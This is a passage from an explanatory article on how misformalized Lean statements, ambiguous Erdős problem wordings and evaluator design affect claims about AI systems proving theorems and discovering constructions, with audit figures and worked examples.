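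Semantic errors often occur in definitions. A contributor trying to define polynomials with only odd coefficients required the coefficient of *xⁱ* to be odd for every natural number *i*. In Lean, *x*² + *x* + 1 also has coefficients of *x*³, *x*⁴ and so on, all equal to 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition. An error like this affects every theorem that uses the definition, even if the theorem's own line of code is correct.

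One Lean statement misrepresented the problem of whether graphs with certain properties exist. In the original problem, the solver may choose the vertices. The translator fixed the vertex set in advance, so the Lean version required such a graph even on a set with one vertex, which is far too small.

One problem in Ben Green's list of open problems relies on an implicit convention. It takes two fairly large sets of whole numbers between 1 and *N*, and asks whether at least one sum of a number from each set must be composite. Mathematicians understand that *N* is meant to be large, but the Lean version covered every *N* from 1 upwards. When *N* = 1, both sets can only be {1}, so the only sum is 2, which is prime.

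Translation errors account for 252 of the 291 repairs, or 87%. In those cases the text was clear, and a careful comparison with the Lean code could have exposed the mistake. But the table includes only errors that somebody found. According to the paper, errors at the source level are the hardest to fix for a Lean expert who does not know the field. Contributors may also be more likely to miss these errors, in which case they are more common than the table shows.

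### Three audits

The 291 repairs do not show how many errors remain. Three audits come closer to showing this, but they used different methods and measured different things.

#### Ammanamanchi and colleagues: a search by program

Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote a dozen programs that look for known hazards in Lean statements. For instance, when one finds a division, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator is not 0, and it reports a finding only if it fails. Other programs look for contradictions among the hypotheses or try small values in search of a counterexample. The team ran the programs on 13 versions of five benchmarks, with 10,318 statements in total, and got 4,833 findings. A machine could certify a defect in 398 of them.

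These findings do not show that almost half the statements contain errors. Seven of the 13 versions are of miniF2F, and two of these contain the same Lean statements, divided differently into training and test sets. The team counted each version separately. One statement can also produce several findings, and most findings are only warnings. The team checked 55 warnings from one benchmark by hand and found that 13 were false alarms, because the statement contained the necessary condition in a form the program had not detected.

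A formal statement can omit a condition and still be correct. A problem from the 1990 AIME, another American competition, has an equation with three fractions whose only positive solution is *x* = 13. The original Lean version assumed that the three denominators were not 0. Ospanov and colleagues removed these assumptions because contestants were not given them. The statement is still true, because no value that makes a denominator 0 satisfies the equation under Lean's convention. But a program that looks for unguarded divisions can flag the new version. The two corrected editions of miniF2F had more findings (181 and 193) than an older edition with the same number of problems (135).

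The 398 certified defects are stronger evidence, but 199 of them are axioms in the files of one benchmark, ProverBench. An axiom is a claim that Lean accepts without proof, so a prover could cite it instead of proving it. Such axioms make a test unreliable, but they don't show that the formal statement is a bad translation. The other defects include 79 counterexamples.

The programs that certify defects also miss most errors of meaning, because they can detect that a denominator may be 0 but not that the textbook asked for something else. In ProofNet, a benchmark of 371 undergraduate problems, they certified only five defects. In *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024) inspected published Lean 4 versions of the same benchmark and found mistakes in 118 entries, or 31.8%.

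To measure the effect on scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 unprovable statements with certified defects and corrected them by hand. The two provers they tested could not have solved any of the originals. On the corrected versions, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Defects can therefore hide some of a prover's ability, but most of these problems were too hard for the two provers even when corrected. On ProofNet, where many original statements were too weak, corrections lowered the scores of the provers the team tested. These opposite errors can partly cancel in a benchmark's overall score, making it look more accurate than it is.

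#### *Formal Conjectures*: a random sample

The audit in *Formal Conjectures* is the closest of the three to a measurement of an error rate. The maintainers had drawn 100 statements at random from those in the collection that were not open problems. After the release, they combined the repairs that contributors had made with manual checks and checks by language models. They found 14 unfaithful statements:

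- Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as the original.
- Four were unprovable, which limits any prover to a score of 96%.
- Three were weaker than the intended claim and could therefore lead to a false success.

The paper treats 14% as a lower bound because the audit may have missed some errors. The sample is also small, so from sampling error alone the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. For the weaker statements, which matter most to someone relying on a proof, the range is from under 1% to about 8%.

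The paper concludes that the errors hardly affect its comparison of provers, and three statements in 100 are few for that purpose. The sample is less reassuring about open research problems, because half of it consists of textbook results and small statements that test or support definitions. Most of those already had proofs in the collection. Nobody has proved the open problems, so people have had fewer chances to notice errors in them.

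#### *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*: a comparison by hand

Ospanov and colleagues compared every formal statement in miniF2F with its ordinary-language version. They found discrepancies in more than half of the 488 problems and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable, 13 of them in the half of the benchmark used for testing. One was unprovable only because it lacked a pair of parentheses.

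Far more problems had become too easy. The team classified 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified, because the translator had added helpful assumptions, left out part of the task or changed the goal. They then tested several provers on the old and new versions. The table gives the number of test problems solved by the strongest and the weakest of the five:

| Group of test problems | Problems | Goedel-V2, old → new | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, old → new |
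|---|---|---|---|
| Unprovable | 13 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 4 |
| Simplified | 40 | 37 → 33 | 29 → 23 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 42 → 36 | 21 → 10 |

On all 244 test problems together, Goedel-V2 fell from 82.0% to 74.2% and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 from 50.0% to 41.0%. The errors in miniF2F had therefore raised the provers' scores on balance, although 13 test problems had been impossible. The three groups explain only part of the drop, since Goedel-V2 solved about 19 fewer problems overall and the gains and losses in the table add up to a loss of only two.

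Some of the rest may be due to how the new statements are written. One problem, for example, asks for the distance between the two points where the curve *y* = *x*² meets the line *x* + *y* = 1. The old Lean version used four real numbers as the points' coordinates. The new one defines the curve and the line as sets in a plane and asks for the distance between the points they share. Ospanov and colleagues list the old version as excessively simplified, but many mathematicians would probably call it the same problem. A prover may fail on the new version because of how Lean represents the plane, not because of the mathematics. The number 81 therefore depends on how closely the team expected a translation to follow the original.

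The team also checked translations by two AI systems, Herald and Kimina. They gave each up to 128 attempts at each test problem and had Lean experts judge the first translation that compiled. The experts accepted 62.7% of Herald's translations and 90.6% of Kimina's. An automated judge based on language models had accepted 97.5% and 98.4%, respectively.

### Auditors also make mistakes

The main example of a missing hypothesis in Ammanamanchi and colleagues comes from a linear algebra exercise in ProofNet. Let *T* be a linear map from a vector space *V* to a vector space *W*, and let its null space be the set of vectors that *T* sends to 0. The exercise assumes that *V* is finite-dimensional and asks for a subspace *U* of *V* that shares only the vector 0 with the null space and whose image under *T* is the range of *T*. The Lean version omits the assumption of finite dimension, which Ammanamanchi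 and colleagues write that the theorem requires.

It does not. The usual argument works for every vector space:

1. Choose a basis of the null space and extend it to a basis of *V*.
2. Let *U* be the subspace that the added basis vectors generate. It shares only 0 with the null space.
3. Every vector *v* in *V* is a sum *k* + *u*, with *k* in the null space and *u* in *U*.
4. Then *T*(*v*) = *T*(*k*) + *T*(*u*) = *T*(*u*), so *T* reaches every vector in its range from *U*.

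Let *T* be differentiation on the space of all real polynomials, which has infinite dimension. The null space of *T* consists of the constants. *U* can be the set of polynomials with constant term 0, since every polynomial is the derivative of one of these.

In infinite dimensions, the first step needs the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that allows infinitely many choices at once. Choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms, so the Lean statement can be proved even though it omits a hypothesis from the textbook. The omission makes the statement more general than the exercise, so anyone who proves it has also solved the exercise.

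This mistake affects how much trust to place in defects that people identify by reading, but not the 398 certified defects, which do not depend on anyone's reading of the problem. Saying that a theorem needs a certain hypothesis is itself a mathematical claim, and the auditors seem to have accepted it here because the textbook included the hypothesis. A counterexample in an infinite-dimensional space would have supported their claim, and looking for one would probably have led them to the proof above.

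Smaller mistakes also occur. The same paper gives 0 as Mathlib's value for the logarithm of a negative number, but Mathlib uses the logarithm of the absolute value, so log(−2) = log 2. Ospanov and colleagues print a corrected multiple-choice question whose Lean version lists the answers 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, while the exam's options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The correct answer, 2, is in both lists, so the statement is still provable.

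The two audits also contradict each other. Ospanov and colleagues report a formal proof for every problem in their corrected miniF2F, while Ammanamanchi and colleagues report three counterexamples in each of its two editions. Unless Lean is inconsistent, a statement cannot have both a proof and a counterexample, so either one of the reports is wrong or the teams examined different files. Anyone with both sets of files could find out which by running the proofs against the disputed statements.

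## Valid proofs of questions nobody meant to ask

Comparing a Lean statement with its source only helps if the source states the intended question. In the collection that *Formal Conjectures* describes, just 16 of the 291 repairs concerned errors in the source. But such errors have affected some of the most widely reported results of AI systems in research mathematics, because many of those results answer questions by Paul Erdős.

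Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems in papers and letters. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website, which by August 2026 listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones. AI companies now treat it as a benchmark. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Erdős sometimes stated problems unclearly, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each.

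### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system built by the start-up Harmonic. The problem had been open for almost 30 years. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev as saying that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute".

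The problem starts with a few different whole numbers *d*, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Now list the powers of each number:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

Is every sufficiently large whole number a sum of entries from these lists, if each entry may appear only once in the sum? (The three 1s are separate entries.)

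It is, and the proof takes a few lines. It relies on a known result called Brown's criterion. Take an endless list of positive whole numbers in increasing order, possibly with repeats, that begins with 1. If each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries from the list. To apply this, merge the lists of powers into one and look at any entry *u*:

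1. For each *d*, let *dᵉ* be the smallest power of *d* that does not come before *u* in the merged list. Then *dᵉ* is at least *u*.
2. The earlier powers of *d* are 1, *d*, *d*² and so on up to *dᵉ*⁻¹. Their sum is (*dᵉ* − 1)/(*d* − 1), which is at least (*u* − 1)/(*d* − 1).
3. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so all the earlier entries together add up to at least *u* − 1.
4. Therefore *u* is at most 1 more than their sum, and the criterion applies.

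Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li posed a harder question in the original 1996 paper. Their lists start at a higher power, so the 1s are missing, and the chosen numbers must have no common factor. With 3, 4 and 7, the merged list begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. No sum of its entries equals 5, 6 or 8, and Brown's criterion no longer settles whether such gaps eventually stop.

Writing alone, Erdős repeated the problem without these conditions in two 1997 collections. In a comment quoted by Mindplex, the mathematician Terence Tao writes that Erdős "omitted a key hypothesis", which made the problem a consequence of Brown's criterion. On the Lean community's chat server, Bloom confirmed that Aristotle had correctly proved something Erdős asked in at least one source, but thought the proof had no bearing on the harder version (Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*).

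Bloom suggested that Erdős may have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, though he called this pure speculation. But he also pointed out that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument. Its four authors may have overlooked it, in which case Erdős could have meant the easy question seriously. The 1997 collections came out after Erdős died, so nobody could ask him which version he meant.

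The Lean statement had a separate problem. When the news broke, Kevin Buzzard wrote in Nguyễn's thread that somebody needed to confirm the formal statement "before everyone goes crazy", because there seemed to be an issue with DeepMind's version. According to *Formal Conjectures*, that version contained an unintended extra hypothesis. A proof that relied on it could have left part of even the easy question open. Aristotle's proof didn't use the hypothesis, so Lean still accepts the proof if the hypothesis is deleted.

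Alexeev wrote that he believed the Lean theorem faithfully formalized a slightly stronger form of the conjecture on Bloom's page, and Bloom agreed. But the page included the version from the 1997 collections, so comparing the theorem with the page could not show whether Erdős had meant that version. Someone had to read the older paper to find out.

Harmonic claimed on its news page that Aristotle had solved multiple open Erdős problems. The mathematician John Baez counts Problem 480 among them, but writes that Aristotle found a trivial proof of it by exploiting a formalization error. The error was in the Lean statement of the problem.

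### Aletheia's 63 correct answers

Problem 124 attracted attention because an AI system had apparently solved it. Measuring how often a correct proof misses the intended problem requires a study that also reports failures, as *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) does. In December 2025, the team gave Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models, all 700 problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. Aletheia does not use Lean. It writes its proofs in ordinary language, and a part of the same system looks for mistakes in them.

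| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems that Aletheia attempted | 700 |
| Answers that its verifier considered potentially correct | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 (79%) proved something other than what Erdős had meant. If Aletheia had written the same arguments in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the 137 flawed ones but accepted these 50.

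The numbers are somewhat uncertain. Most of the mathematicians in the first round of grading were not experts in the relevant fields, and they worked quickly to narrow the pool, so they may have misjudged some answers. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

Some of the 50 mismatches came from mistakes in Erdős's papers or in the website's copies of them. More often, the wording was adequate for anyone who knew the site's conventions, which the team had not given to Aletheia. So the 79% also does not mean that most open Erdős problems are badly worded. Feng and colleagues mention the word "convolution", which has two standard meanings in number theory. Suppose a problem concerns the convolution of the set of primes with itself at the number 10. In one sense, this counts the ways to write 10 as a sum of two primes: 3 + 7, 5 + 5 and 7 +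 3. In the other, it counts the ways to write 10 as a product of two primes, 2 · 5 and 5 · 2, so a correct proof using this sense would not answer a question about sums.

Feng and colleagues conclude that formal verification cannot help with these difficulties, but this seems slightly too strong for conventions. A Lean statement has to use one of the two definitions of convolution, so the prover can't choose the easier one. But the translator has to choose the right one, and the kernel can't check that choice.

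The team had not expected this part of the work to be so difficult. The longest step was checking whether the correct answers addressed the intended problem and whether anyone had already published them. Five of the 13 remaining answers seemed new at the time, though Quanta Magazine later counted four.

### Problems 75, 728 and 741

An easy solution often reveals a faulty statement, as it did for Problem 124. The statement of Problem 75 was also faulty, but the problem had no trivial solution. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges between some of them. The chromatic number of a graph is the fewest colours needed to colour its points so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Erdős asked for a graph whose chromatic number is ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable infinity, and in which every large finite part contains many points with no edges between them.

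Aletheia correctly answered that such a graph exists, using a theorem that Chris Lambie-Hanson published in 2020. Outside experts then told the team that this was not the intended problem. Bloom's site had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had misstated it. He had stated it correctly in two other papers.

In the appendix on Problem 75, Feng and colleagues also discuss a stronger version of the question, whose statement omits the condition that the graph may have only ℵ₁ points. Another internal model had answered that version with a graph that has far more points. Its proof also contained an invalid step, which the team repaired by assuming the continuum hypothesis, an extra axiom about the sizes of infinite sets. Lean's kernel would have rejected the invalid step but accepted the size of the graph, since nothing in the question ruled it out.

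**Problem 728** concerns how far *a* + *b* can exceed *n* when *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·(*a* + *b* − *n*)!. Erdős was interested in an excess of about log *n*. But if *a* = *b* = *n*, both products equal *n*!·*n*!, so the first divides the second, and the excess is *n*, far larger than log *n*. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains that such examples can be excluded by requiring *a* and *b* to be at most (1 − ε)*n* for some fixed ε > 0.

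In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to produce a Lean proof that the intended kind of example exists. The proof shows that, for any constants 0 < *C*₁ < *C*₂, the excess lies between *C*₁ log *n* and *C*₂ log *n* in infinitely many cases. Sothanaphan describes this as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system on its own. The new Lean theorem differs from an older one in DeepMind's collection, and a Hacker News comment, *To clear up a few misconceptions*, describes the new version as closer to what Erdős intended. People still had to decide that the proof answered his question. The comment also argues that checking a short statement is easier than finding an error on an obscure line of a long proof. That is probably true of the Lean code, but the code alone doesn't show what Erdős had in mind.

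**Problem 741** leaves the term "density" undefined. Its first part asks whether any set *A* of whole numbers for which the sums of two members have positive density can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. Density is the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, but this share may not approach a single value as more numbers are counted. For example, numbers with an even number of digits make up about 91% of the numbers up to 99 but only about 9% of those up to 999, and the share keeps swinging between roughly these values. This set therefore has an upper density of 10/11 and a lower density of 1/11, but no natural density, which exists only when the share does approach a single value.

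Erdős did not specify which type of density he meant, and the answer depends on it. An AI agent from Google DeepMind disproved the claim for natural density and proved it for upper density, according to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). The question is still open for lower density.

When the person who posed a problem is alive, the solvers can ask what they meant. The same agent solved a problem from Ben Green's list in a version where certain functions take real values. Green explained that he had meant complex values. The team then used numerical experiments to find a candidate counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that it worked.

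### Why accepted results can be worse than the collection

All these mistakes made a problem easier than its author intended, or at least different enough that a system could solve it. A system that attempts a large collection tends to succeed on the easiest statements, and statements with mistakes are often easy. Because of this selection effect, flawed statements can make up a much larger share of the successes than of the whole collection.

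Suppose a share *m* of the statements in a collection is unfaithful. A system resolves a share *u* of the unfaithful statements and a share *f* of the faithful ones, where resolving means finding a proof or a disproof. If nobody reviews the results, the unfaithful share among the resolved statements is

*mu* / (*mu* + (1 − *m*)*f*).

Here are two examples for a collection of 1,000 statements. The percentages are illustrative, not measurements.

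| *m* | *u* | *f* | Unfaithful statements resolved | Faithful statements resolved | Unfaithful share of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| 5% | 90% | 40% | 45 | 380 | 11% |

In the first example, only one statement in 20 is unfaithful, but more than half of the results come from unfaithful statements because the system is 25 times as likely to resolve an unfaithful statement as a faithful one. In the second example, the system is much stronger, and this ratio falls to 2.25. Unfaithful statements produce a smaller share of the results, although the number of these results rises from 25 to 45.

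The effect is therefore greatest where faithful statements are hardest to prove, as in a collection of difficult open problems. A valid proof of a difficult conjecture should make people more suspicious of the statement than a valid proof of a homework exercise. But mathematicians have usually examined the wording of a famous conjecture more closely, which lowers *m*.

Half of the 14 unfaithful statements in the random sample from DeepMind's collection were at least as hard as the originals. Even an easy one may not produce a success, because a statement that is false as written can do so only if the rules count disproofs.

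The Aletheia study fits this pattern. If a fifth of the 700 problems could be misread in a way that changed them, Aletheia would have produced acceptable proofs for 50 of those 140 problems (36%) but only 13 of the other 560 (2%). The fifth is a guess, and Aletheia may have misread some well-written problems, so this calculation shows only that ratios like the one in the first example are plausible.

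The maintainers of DeepMind's collection of Lean statements regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on them. According to *Formal Conjectures*, inspecting the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand "primarily reveals misformalizations".

Reviewing the results helps a great deal. In the first example, a reviewer would have to read only the 44 resolved statements instead of all 1,000. If they caught nine out of ten unfaithful ones, the unfaithful share would drop from 57% to about 12%, which is still more than twice the share in the original collection.

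### AlphaProof Nexus and the nine Erdős problems

The agent that worked on Problem 741 and Green's problem is part of AlphaProof Nexus, a system in which Gemini models write Lean proofs and revise them using Lean's error messages. The agent can also call AlphaProof to prove smaller steps. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran the agent on all 353 open Erdős statements then in DeepMind's collection. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, they report that it resolved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem.

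Nine of 353 is 2.5%, close to the 2% used for *f* in the first example. With that example's values for *m* and *u*, the agent would also have resolved about nine unfaithful statements, so about half of its raw results would have been misleading.

After each success, experts confirmed that the Lean statement captured the original conjecture. The paper does not make clear whether everything the agent resolved passed this review, or whether the nine are what remained after the team removed some misformalized statements. Without knowing how many, if any, were removed, readers cannot compare the raw results with the formula.

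At least two early results led the team to change the wording of a problem. The agent first found proofs about natural density for Problems 741(i) and 125. The team then changed the wording to upper density for 741(i) and lower density for 125, and the agent resolved those versions too. This supports the general prediction that successes expose doubtful statements, but not any particular percentage.

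Even faithful statements leave room for disagreement about how many problems the agent solved. The abstract speaks of nine Erdős problems, but the nine are Lean statements, and some are variants or parts of the same problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, of whom the first works at the research organisation Epoch AI, counted again:

| Erdős problem | Lean statements resolved | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 125, 152 and 846 | 3 | Solved |
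| 26 | 1 | Solved, by disproving a weaker variant |
| 741 | 2 | Listed as solved, but part (i) depends on the meaning of "density" |
| 12 | 2 | Still open, with two of three parts settled |
| 138 | 1 | Still open, with only a variant settled |

The nine statements come from seven problems, and the agent unambiguously resolved four of these. Another mathematician, Tenenbaum, posed the variant of Problem 26, but it counts because disproving a weaker claim also disproves the stronger one. Erdős posed the variant of Problem 138 himself, but settling it did not settle the main question. The recount does not imply that any Lean statement is wrong, but it shows that a reader who sees "nine problems" may think the proofs establish more than they do.

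For their own benchmark, Adamczewski and Bloom used 68 open conjectures that Bloom chose for their interest and difficulty. Where a problem had several readings, he picked the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This makes an unintended easy solution less likely. Bloom also reviewed the 18 statements that an AI system had translated for the benchmark.

The best of five AI models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, or two conjectures, and the others scored zero. With scores this low, a single additional statement that was easy by mistake could raise GPT-6 Astra's score by half and give every other model a score above zero.

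### Integer sequences

Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested their agent on conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences. They had Gemini select 500 of 2,649 open conjectures and translate them into Lean. They excluded eight for technical reasons, and the agent proved 44 of the remaining 492.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) argues that conjectures about integer sequences are relatively safe to translate by machine because they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations. A statement in another field may depend on a long chain of Mathlib definitions, each of which the translator has to understand.

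Sequences also come with test data, because the database lists the first terms of each one. Tsoukalas and colleagues required the agent to prove that the Lean definition produced the right first few terms before it attempted a conjecture. Take the sequence that counts the divisors of *n*, which begins 1, 2, 2, 3, 2, 4. If a translator forgot to count *n* itself, the definition would give 0, 1, 1, 2, 1, 3, and the test would fail at the first term. Problem 75 has no similar test, because nobody can list the points of an uncountable graph and compare them with a reference.

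The tests check the definition of the sequence but not the conjecture about it. If the conjecture covers only *n* greater than 10 and the Lean version covers every *n*, all the first terms will still be correct. The tests can also miss a wrong definition, because two definitions can agree on the first few terms and differ later.

Adamczewski writes that a person reviewed all 44 conjectures the agent had resolved and found no misformalizations. If 5% of the 492 statements had been unfaithful and the agent had resolved 90% of those, the reviewer should have found about 22, or about four if only 1% had been unfaithful. This suggests that very few of the statements were both wrong and easy. But Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the 44 as conjectures that a review "found to be correctly formalized and previously unproven", which could mean that the reviewers had discarded others. In that case,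 the absence of errors among the 44 would be weak evidence about the whole collection.

The results from OEIS Open, the benchmark Adamczewski built from the same 492 conjectures, have had less review. He gave general-purpose language models a few simple tools and up to $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 (30%), more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a limit of $200 each.

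These higher success rates make the selection effect weaker than it is for Erdős problems. The rates may partly reflect how little attention the conjectures had received. The prolific mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun proposed 37% of the conjectures, and 47% have no links or references in their database entries. An obscure conjecture can be easy even if its Lean statement is correct, so an easy proof is weaker evidence of a mistake here.

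Adamczewski did not recheck the translations. He considers it likely that some are unfaithful and that these are easier to resolve, but he doubts that they favour one language model over another. This is a reasonable defence of using the benchmark to compare models, but some of the 147 results may not settle the conjectures their proposers had in mind.

He did find one technical problem when he checked Claude Opus 4.8's proofs with a second program. It rejected the submissions for five conjectures because the Lean versions of those conjectures had what he calls "an unusual defect". It also accepted two proofs that the first program had rejected only because that program ran out of resources, so the total fell from 147 to 144. The second program compared Lean code with Lean code, so it could not detect an unfaithful translation that had no technical defect.

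A person had reviewed 44 conjectures, so at least 103 of the original 147 were unreviewed. If 1% of the 492 statements were unfaithful and the model resolved 90% of those, about four of its 147 results would be misleading. If 5% were unfaithful, about 22 would be. A reader could find the actual number by comparing the unreviewed statements with their database entries.

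## What the scoring code in FunSearch and AlphaEvolve measures

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. An evaluator usually returns a number, and what a high number means depends on how the code computes it. The evaluators that people have written for FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are roughly of three kinds:

| Evaluator | Examples | What a high score proves | What it only suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
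| Exact check of a finite object | Cap sets, matrix multiplication | An object of this quality exists | No better object exists |
| Numerical approximation of a continuous condition | Touching spheres, areas and volumes | The computed value is good | The true value is equally good |
| Performance on samples or in a simulator | Bin packing, data-centre scheduling | The candidate did well on these cases | It will do well on others |

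### What people write and what the search can change

AlphaEvolve's users put two comment markers around the part of the program that may change. The rest, including the evaluator, stays fixed. Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, calls the evaluator "immutable mathematics", because changing it changes the meaning of the experiment. One of his examples is the problem of packing equal circles into a square with sides of length 1 so that the circles are as large as possible. A minimal version for three circles could look like this:

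```
from itertools import combinations
from math import dist

# EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
def propose_centres():
    return [(0.25, 0.25), (0.75, 0.25), (0.25, 0.75)]
# EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

def evaluate():
    centres = propose_centres()
    if len(centres) != 3:
        return {"radius": -1}
    to_wall = min(min(x, 1 - x, y, 1 - y) for x, y in centres)
    to_neighbour = min(dist(p, q) for p, q in combinations(centres, 2)) / 2
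    return {"radius": min(to_wall, to_neighbour)}
```

The evolved function returns only the centres. The evaluator computes the largest radius at which the circles neither overlap nor cross the sides, so a candidate can't raise its score by reporting a false radius. The starting program scores 0.25, and the best possible score is about 0.254. The line with `len` is the only part of the code that requires three circles. Without it, a program that placed two circles could score about 0.29.

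The user's description of the problem goes into the language models' prompts, so it affects what AlphaEvolve finds but not how a given candidate is scored. Georgiev and colleagues saw how much a description can matter when they looked for small Nikodym sets. In such a set, every point of the plane has a line through it that lies inside the set, except perhaps for the point itself. In a plane with *q*² points, where *q* is the square of a prime, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* points. When the team reran the experiment and mentioned in the prompt that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) points was possible, AlphaEvolve found sets that did so.

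Google now sells AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers. According to InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026), the evaluator runs on the customer's own computers. The service sends out candidate programs and gets back scores, possibly with short diagnostic notes. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* states that the service "strictly maximizes all numerical metrics". It has no independent way to detect a score that measures the wrong thing.

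An evaluator has to both guide the search and judge the result, and Google's advice on combining these tasks is not entirely consistent. Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns* recommends partial credit, such as a score of 0.8 for passing four out of five tests, and prefers graded penalties even for hard constraints. *Quantify the optimization target*, also from Google Cloud, recommends giving any incorrect candidate a failure score, however fast or efficient it is. Partial credit makes sense during the search, because a program that passes four tests may be a good starting point for the next attempt. That program is still wrong as a final answer, so users who give partial credit need a separate yes-or-no check before they accept a result.

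Writing an evaluator can take an afternoon or much longer. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. Bäuerle and colleagues describe experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Some of this difference may arise because writing a first version takes less time than getting it right. Bérczi had Gemini models suggest and write evaluators, and relied on mathematical judgement and the literature for the test cases.

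### Exact checks: cap sets and matrix multiplication

FunSearch's cap sets are the simplest case. In two dimensions, the vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set, because no three of them sum to (0,0) when 3 counts as 0. Adding (2,2) breaks the rule twice:

- (0,0) + (1,1) + (2,2) = (3,3), which counts as (0,0)
- (0,1) + (1,0) + (2,2) = (3,3), which again counts as (0,0)

FunSearch's evolved priority function can change the order in which the human-written skeleton tries the vectors, but it can't change the rule for accepting them. Even a useless function therefore produces a valid cap set, though a small one.

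Take the constant function that FunSearch started from, and suppose the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order. In two dimensions, it then adds (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), adds (1,0) and (1,1), and skips everything else. In any dimension, it ends up with exactly the vectors that contain no 2:

1. Three different vectors of 0s and 1s can't sum to zero, since every position would have to be 0 + 0 + 0 or 1 + 1 + 1, which would make the vectors identical.
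2. Take a vector that contains a 2. Replace its 2s with 0s to get a second vector and with 1s to get a third. The three sum to zero, and the other two come earlier in the order, so the program has already added them and must skip this one.

In eight dimensions, this gives 2⁸ = 256 vectors. The function that FunSearch found gives 512, so changing the order doubled the size of the set.

The set of 512 vectors that FunSearch found doesn't show that a set of 513 is impossible, and neither do the millions of programs that scored lower. Anyone can check the vectors with a new program that doesn't use FunSearch or its evaluator, so a bug in the original evaluator wouldn't affect that check.

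**Matrix multiplication** looks different, because a method has to work for infinitely many matrices. A finite check can still cover them all. The same thing happens in a smaller problem, multiplying two complex numbers *a* + *bi* and *c* + *di*. The product is (*ac* − *bd*) + (*ad* + *bc*)*i*, which seems to need four multiplications, but three are enough:

- *m*₁ = *ac*
- *m*₂ = *bd*
- *m*₃ = (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)

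The real part is *m*₁ − *m*₂ and the imaginary part is *m*₃ − *m*₁ − *m*₂. You can check this by expanding the brackets and comparing the coefficients of *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd*. If they match, the method works for all values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*.

AlphaEvolve's method for 4×4 matrices has the same structure. Call the 16 entries of the first matrix *aᵢ*, those of the second *bⱼ* and those of the product *cₖ*. Each of the 48 multiplications multiplies a weighted sum of the *aᵢ*, with weights *uᵣᵢ*, by a weighted sum of the *bⱼ*, with weights *vᵣⱼ*. Each *cₖ* is then a weighted sum of the 48 results, with weights *wᵣₖ*. The method is correct if, for every *i*, *j* and *k*,

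*u*₁ᵢ*v*₁ⱼ*w*₁ₖ + *u*₂ᵢ*v*₂ⱼ*w*₂ₖ + … + *u*₄₈ᵢ*v*₄₈ⱼ*w*₄₈ₖ

equals 1 when *aᵢbⱼ* appears in the usual formula for *cₖ*, and 0 otherwise. That makes 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations, of which 64 have a 1 on the right-hand side. Mathematicians call such a set of weights a tensor decomposition.

Here AlphaEvolve could change much more code than FunSearch could. According to Google DeepMind, people supplied a standard optimization algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce an error, and AlphaEvolve rewrote large parts of it. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Before judging a decomposition, the evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers so that the result was exact.

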